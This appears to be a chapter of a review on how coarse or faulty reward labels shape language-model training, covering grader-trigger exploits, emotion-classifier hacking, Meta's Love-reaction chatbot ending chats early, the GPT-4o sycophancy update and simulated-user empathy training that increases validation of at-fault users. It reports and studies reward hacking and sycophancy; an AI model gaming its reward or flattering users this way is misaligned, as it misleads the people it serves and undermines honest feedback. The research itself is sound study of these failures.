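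Equal rewards within a group become more common as a policy improves. If each reply in a group of four independently has a 50 percent chance of the top grade, all four get it 6 percent of the time. This rises to 66 percent of the time if each reply's chance is 90 percent, and to 96 percent if it is 99 percent. Larger groups delay the problem. With 16 replies and a 90 percent chance for each, only 19 percent of groups get all top grades. A coarse grade may therefore work well early in training and provide almost no guidance later.

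### Pass or fail

Despite these limits, some of the most successful training uses the coarsest possible reward. Automatic checks of mathematics and code usually give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so a nearly right answer gets the same reward as a completely wrong one. Models still learn because they often pass on some attempts and fail on others, and the developer wants them to pass.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when such a check makes mistakes. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with four attempts per problem. A program could grade every answer perfectly, so the researchers could add one kind of error at a time. Gupta and Joshi report the percentages:

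| Error added to the check | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | Rise to 85.6% |
| Random mistakes | Rise more slowly, mostly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Rise more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stall at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stall at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Fall to 0.6% |

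All six rewards are equally coarse, so the differences come from the checker's errors. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic. When it was "python", the policy learned to write something resembling code, followed by an invented result, instead of doing the arithmetic. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the damage, because a trigger that is rare at first can spread to nearly every answer.

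Random errors do less harm because the policy can't learn to cause them. If a check accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

With 20 percent errors of each kind, the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.6 but still favors right answers. This tolerance has limits. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, flipping the rewards on 40 percent of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test by only about four points, while Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed at 30 percent.

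By about step 50, the check that accepted near misses was rewarding nearly every wrong answer, which left the policy little to learn from. Whether a label is coarse or wrong depends on what the developer wants from it. This check is wrong if the developer needs exact sums, but if an estimate is enough, it is a correct coarse label and the policy had finished learning. A chatbot's reply has to do several things at once, and few of them have an exact test.

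### Cheap ways to earn a label

Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot with the probability that a classifier assigns to "joy". "I'm glad the biopsy was clear" might score 0.90, and the same sentence followed by "Yay!!!" might score 0.99. In group-relative training, that gap is large enough that the policy will learn to add the exclamation marks. The classifier learned to separate joyful messages from others that people had written, and cheerful words are excellent evidence for that. People seldom write messages padded with cheerful words, so training did little to teach the classifier to distinguish them from joyful ones.

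In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as the answer. In one model, "LOVE" came first with 4.56, while "love" got 4.34, and "wonder", "HOPE" and "JOY" were also near the top. These are reasonable answers, so the ranking isn't a fault in itself, but it suggests that a policy could easily gain a few tenths of a point, for example by using capital letters. The rankings differed greatly between reward models, and the researchers didn't train a policy on any of them.

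*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that had to name the emotions in a video clip and also exploited its reward, by producing long lists of emotion words. The paper attributes this to the scoring rule, which ignored synonyms, so repeating an idea was not penalized and every additional word was another chance to match the label. The researchers added a penalty for naming too many emotions.

In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a speech model, CosyVoice2, against a classifier with five emotion categories: angry, happy, sad, surprised and fearful. They used DiffRO, which passes the reward model's gradient directly to the policy. The gradient specifies exactly which small changes in sound raise the score. The speech model learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants, which the classifier misclassified as emotion.

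The researchers then made the classifier harder to fool. They softened its labels, so that a clip marked "angry" counted as 92 percent angry and 2 percent each of the others. They also trained it on mixed clips and on slightly distorted internal representations of the sound. Twenty Mandarin speakers rated 50 sentences from each system from 1 to 5:

| Training | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
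| Original model | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Imitation of emotional recordings | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Reward from the ordinary classifier | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| Reward from the robust classifier | 3.78 | 3.81 |

The ordinary classifier's reward made speech more emotional but apparently less natural. Wang and colleagues call its naturalness score substantially lower than imitation's, which overstates a gap of 0.11 when the 95 percent margins are 0.13 and 0.07. Comparing the last two rows is more informative about coarseness. Both classifiers used the same five categories, and softening the labels evenly added no information about which emotions a clip mixed, so the improvement came from judging the same coarse label more reliably. *HPRO* (2026), a later speech project, instead adds training signals from speech recognition to keep the words accurate, since speech can score high on emotion without being intelligible.

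### Love reactions at Meta

In the best-documented case with real users, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a classifier to predict whether a user would mark a reply from the Meta AI chatbot with a heart, called a Love reaction. Only about 0.1 percent of replies got one. Before anyone trained a model against the classifier, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

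The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had a reward for helpfulness with weight 0.7 and one for safety with weight 0.3. They differed in the weight on predicted Love reactions, and each version answered at least a million prompts from users:

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
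|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users clicked the heart more often, so the policy had not merely exploited the classifier's errors. Its replies became more cheerful but barely changed in length. It also ended conversations too early. Both versions trained for Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and in one example the chatbot answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

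Han and colleagues trace this to the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart. Users tended to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, when the chatbot was saying goodbye anyway. The label recorded the heart but not the reason for it, so the farewell got some of the credit for the conversation.

Only 0.1 percent of replies received a Love reaction before the 28 percent rise, so the rise amounts to about three more hearts per 10,000 replies, while about 200 more replies per 10,000 contained "bye". The label "no Love reaction" covers the other 99.9 percent of replies, and it doesn't distinguish a satisfied user who never clicks hearts from one who gave up in annoyance. The labels are accurate, since every heart in the data was real, but they are too coarse to record this difference. Han and colleagues suggest counting Love reactions only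 when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, which would supply some of the missing information.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

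Besides using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, OpenAI's update changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favors agreeable replies, so it probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

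Training against a coarse reward could plausibly make a policy more flattering. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a reward model learns to associate agreement with approval, and how the policy then exaggerates that association. A thumbs up can mean that a reply was correct, funny or flattering. If flattery is the easiest of these to produce on every topic, a policy will produce more of it.

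A finer scale might not have helped much, though. A user who enjoys hearing that a rash plan is brilliant might give the reply five stars out of five. The stars would measure the user's pleasure more precisely, but not whether the advice was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback". That is a fault in the choice of question, and more grades would not fix it.

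OpenAI's tests before release shared this weakness. The company tried the update on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which measure whether people like a model. The results were good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well.

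### Emotions as rewards

Researchers hoped to learn from people's emotional reactions long before chatbots had millions of users. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 17 people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care how it did, but nobody told them that their facial reactions would be used for training.

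An earlier system classified facial expressions as emotions, then used a fixed rule to turn each emotion into feedback. Cui and colleagues skipped the emotion label because a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Their neural network predicted the probability of each reward directly from face and head movements, so it learned from the data how smiles related to reward in that setting.

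The faces contained only modest information. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three kinds of event from best to worst. On average they ordered about 60 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the best researcher ordered 78 percent correctly. Cui and colleagues nevertheless used live reactions to improve the taxi's behavior, and applied the same network to a robot sorting cans.

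Recent work on chatbots mostly replaces the human face with a simulated user. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays a person with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. It updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply, and the final score divided by 100 becomes the reward for the whole conversation. The paper calls these rewards verifiable because the simulator derives each change through explicit reasoning steps, but nobody checks them against a real person's feelings during training.

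Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test of emotional support, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its score on a mathematics test fell by about one point. However, training and testing used the same kind of simulated user, played by default by the same language model, so the policy may have partly learned what that simulator rewards. Praise also became much more frequent during training. Wang and colleagues interpret this as part of a move toward genuine empathy, but the emotion score can't distinguish comfort that helps from comfort that merely pleases.

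Making the simulated users harder to please didn't fix this. Training with users who were more reserved and accepted fewer of the chatbot's strategies lowered the policy's score from 79.2 to 66.4. The policy also did worse when tested on these harder users, scoring 44.7 against 59.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that strict users give a weak model too little feedback to learn from, much as a pass-or-fail check does when every attempt fails.

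### Users who want to hear that they were right

About a quarter of RLVER's simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied that share from 0 to 50 percent and kept the rest of the training the same. They also fixed the scale of the advantages, so that a given difference in reward had the same effect in every run. They then gave each trained model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of the writers to be in the wrong.

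Before training, the model told 34 percent of the writers at fault that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users left this figure almost unchanged, but each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised it by three to four points. The increase was nearly the same for writers who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points).

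The models could still tell the two groups of writers apart. The researchers measured this with signal-detection theory, which treats the model as endorsing a writer whenever the evidence in the writer's favor exceeds some threshold. Its ability to discriminate is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of blameless writers it endorses, $F$ is the share of writers at fault it endorses, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The starting model's rates of 61 and 34 percent give a $d'$ of about 0.69. Going from no validation-seekers to 50 percent lowered the threshold by 0.46 and didn't reduce $d'$. If $d'$ had stayed exactly the same, the two rates would have become 77 and 52 percent. The policy had become more willing to endorse everyone.

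This is an effect of hidden context during training. A policy trained without information about who wants validation learns one standard for the whole population, which is the kind of averaging Siththaranjan and colleagues' theory predicts. When Zhang and colleagues gave the policy each user's goal during training, it endorsed users seeking validation at least 96 percent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with others. Supplying the missing information changed whom the policy flattered but didn't make it more honest overall.

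Zhang and colleagues also replaced the emotion score with a rating from 1 to 10 for the whole conversation, given by a judge that saw neither the user's private goal nor the emotion score. When half of the users sought validation, the model endorsed writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty more often than it did after training without such users. The increase was 13 points with the rating and 17 points with the emotion score, so the scale of 101 values did no better than the scale of ten, and if anything a little worse. The judge could still read the simulated users' pleased or displeased replies, so the rating probably passed on the same preference.

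These results come from simulated users and mainly one family of small models, and the size of the effect varied widely between runs. Still, the design rules out several other explanations, including how far each policy had moved from the starting model. Five of six publicly released models trained for empathy also endorsed at-fault writers more often than their starting models did, even when the writer had asked for honesty. This evidence is weaker because those models differ from their starting models in many ways. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy didn't detect the change because they don't separate people who deserve reassurance from people who don't.

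### Summaries that lose their emotional tone

Training can also remove emotion from summaries. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, scored the sentiment of each summary with a separate classifier, and measured how much the scores varied. Low variance could mean that the summaries were all neutral or all equally cheerful, but in a small test with 50 pairs, three people found the RLHF summaries more neutral.

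Coarse labels may be one cause of neutral wording, because raters who choose the better summary may care mostly about accuracy, and their choices don't record tone separately. Merging the scores of raters with different tastes can also favor neutral wording, which Krasitskii and colleagues suggest is a safe choice when raters disagree. If half of the raters give a vivid summary a 5 and the other half give it a 1, while everyone gives a neutral one a 4, the neutral summary wins on average, 4 to 3. Grading on a scale finer than these five points would give the same result.

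The researchers' main explanation is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In their account, it holds down rare and variable words, which are often the emotional ones. They support this by varying the penalty's strength $\beta$:

| Model | Variance of sentiment |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.210 |
| Trained, $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.184 |
| Trained, $\beta = 0.10$ | 0.121 |
| Trained, $\beta = 0.20$ | 0.073 |

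The variance falls as the penalty grows, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation. The penalty pulls the policy toward the starting model, which has the highest variance in the table. In the formula for the best policy, $e^{r/\beta}$ approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows, so a strong enough penalty must bring the variance back to the starting model's 0.210. The penalty may have a different effect over a limited range or in a short training run, but the paper doesn't explain why strengthening it should move the summaries further from the starting model.

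The paper also attributes 82 percent of the suppression of emotional words to the penalty, but according to its own table, 82 percent is the share of the penalty's effects on these words that were negative. The corresponding figures are 58 percent for the reward model and 75 percent for another part of the training algorithm, so the three figures are not shares of the total suppression. A companion paper by the same group, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), does give such shares, attributing 62 percent of the suppression to the penalty and 28 percent to the reward.

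The researchers tried to remedy the loss by weakening the penalty by 30 percent for emotional words only. The variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158, recovering about two fifths of what training had removed. This is better evidence that the penalty may affect tone in their setup, though the reason is unclear. DPO, which also keeps the policy near the starting model, reduced the variance too.

Neither paper can show whether coarse labels contributed, because neither compares label schemes or includes a run without the penalty. The reward model may even have been right, if raters preferred neutral summaries of news. To test whether the labels contributed, researchers could have the same raters judge the same summaries twice, once with only an overall choice and once with a separate grade for how well the summary keeps the original's tone. They could then train on each set of labels at several penalty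 strengths, including zero, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the penalty.
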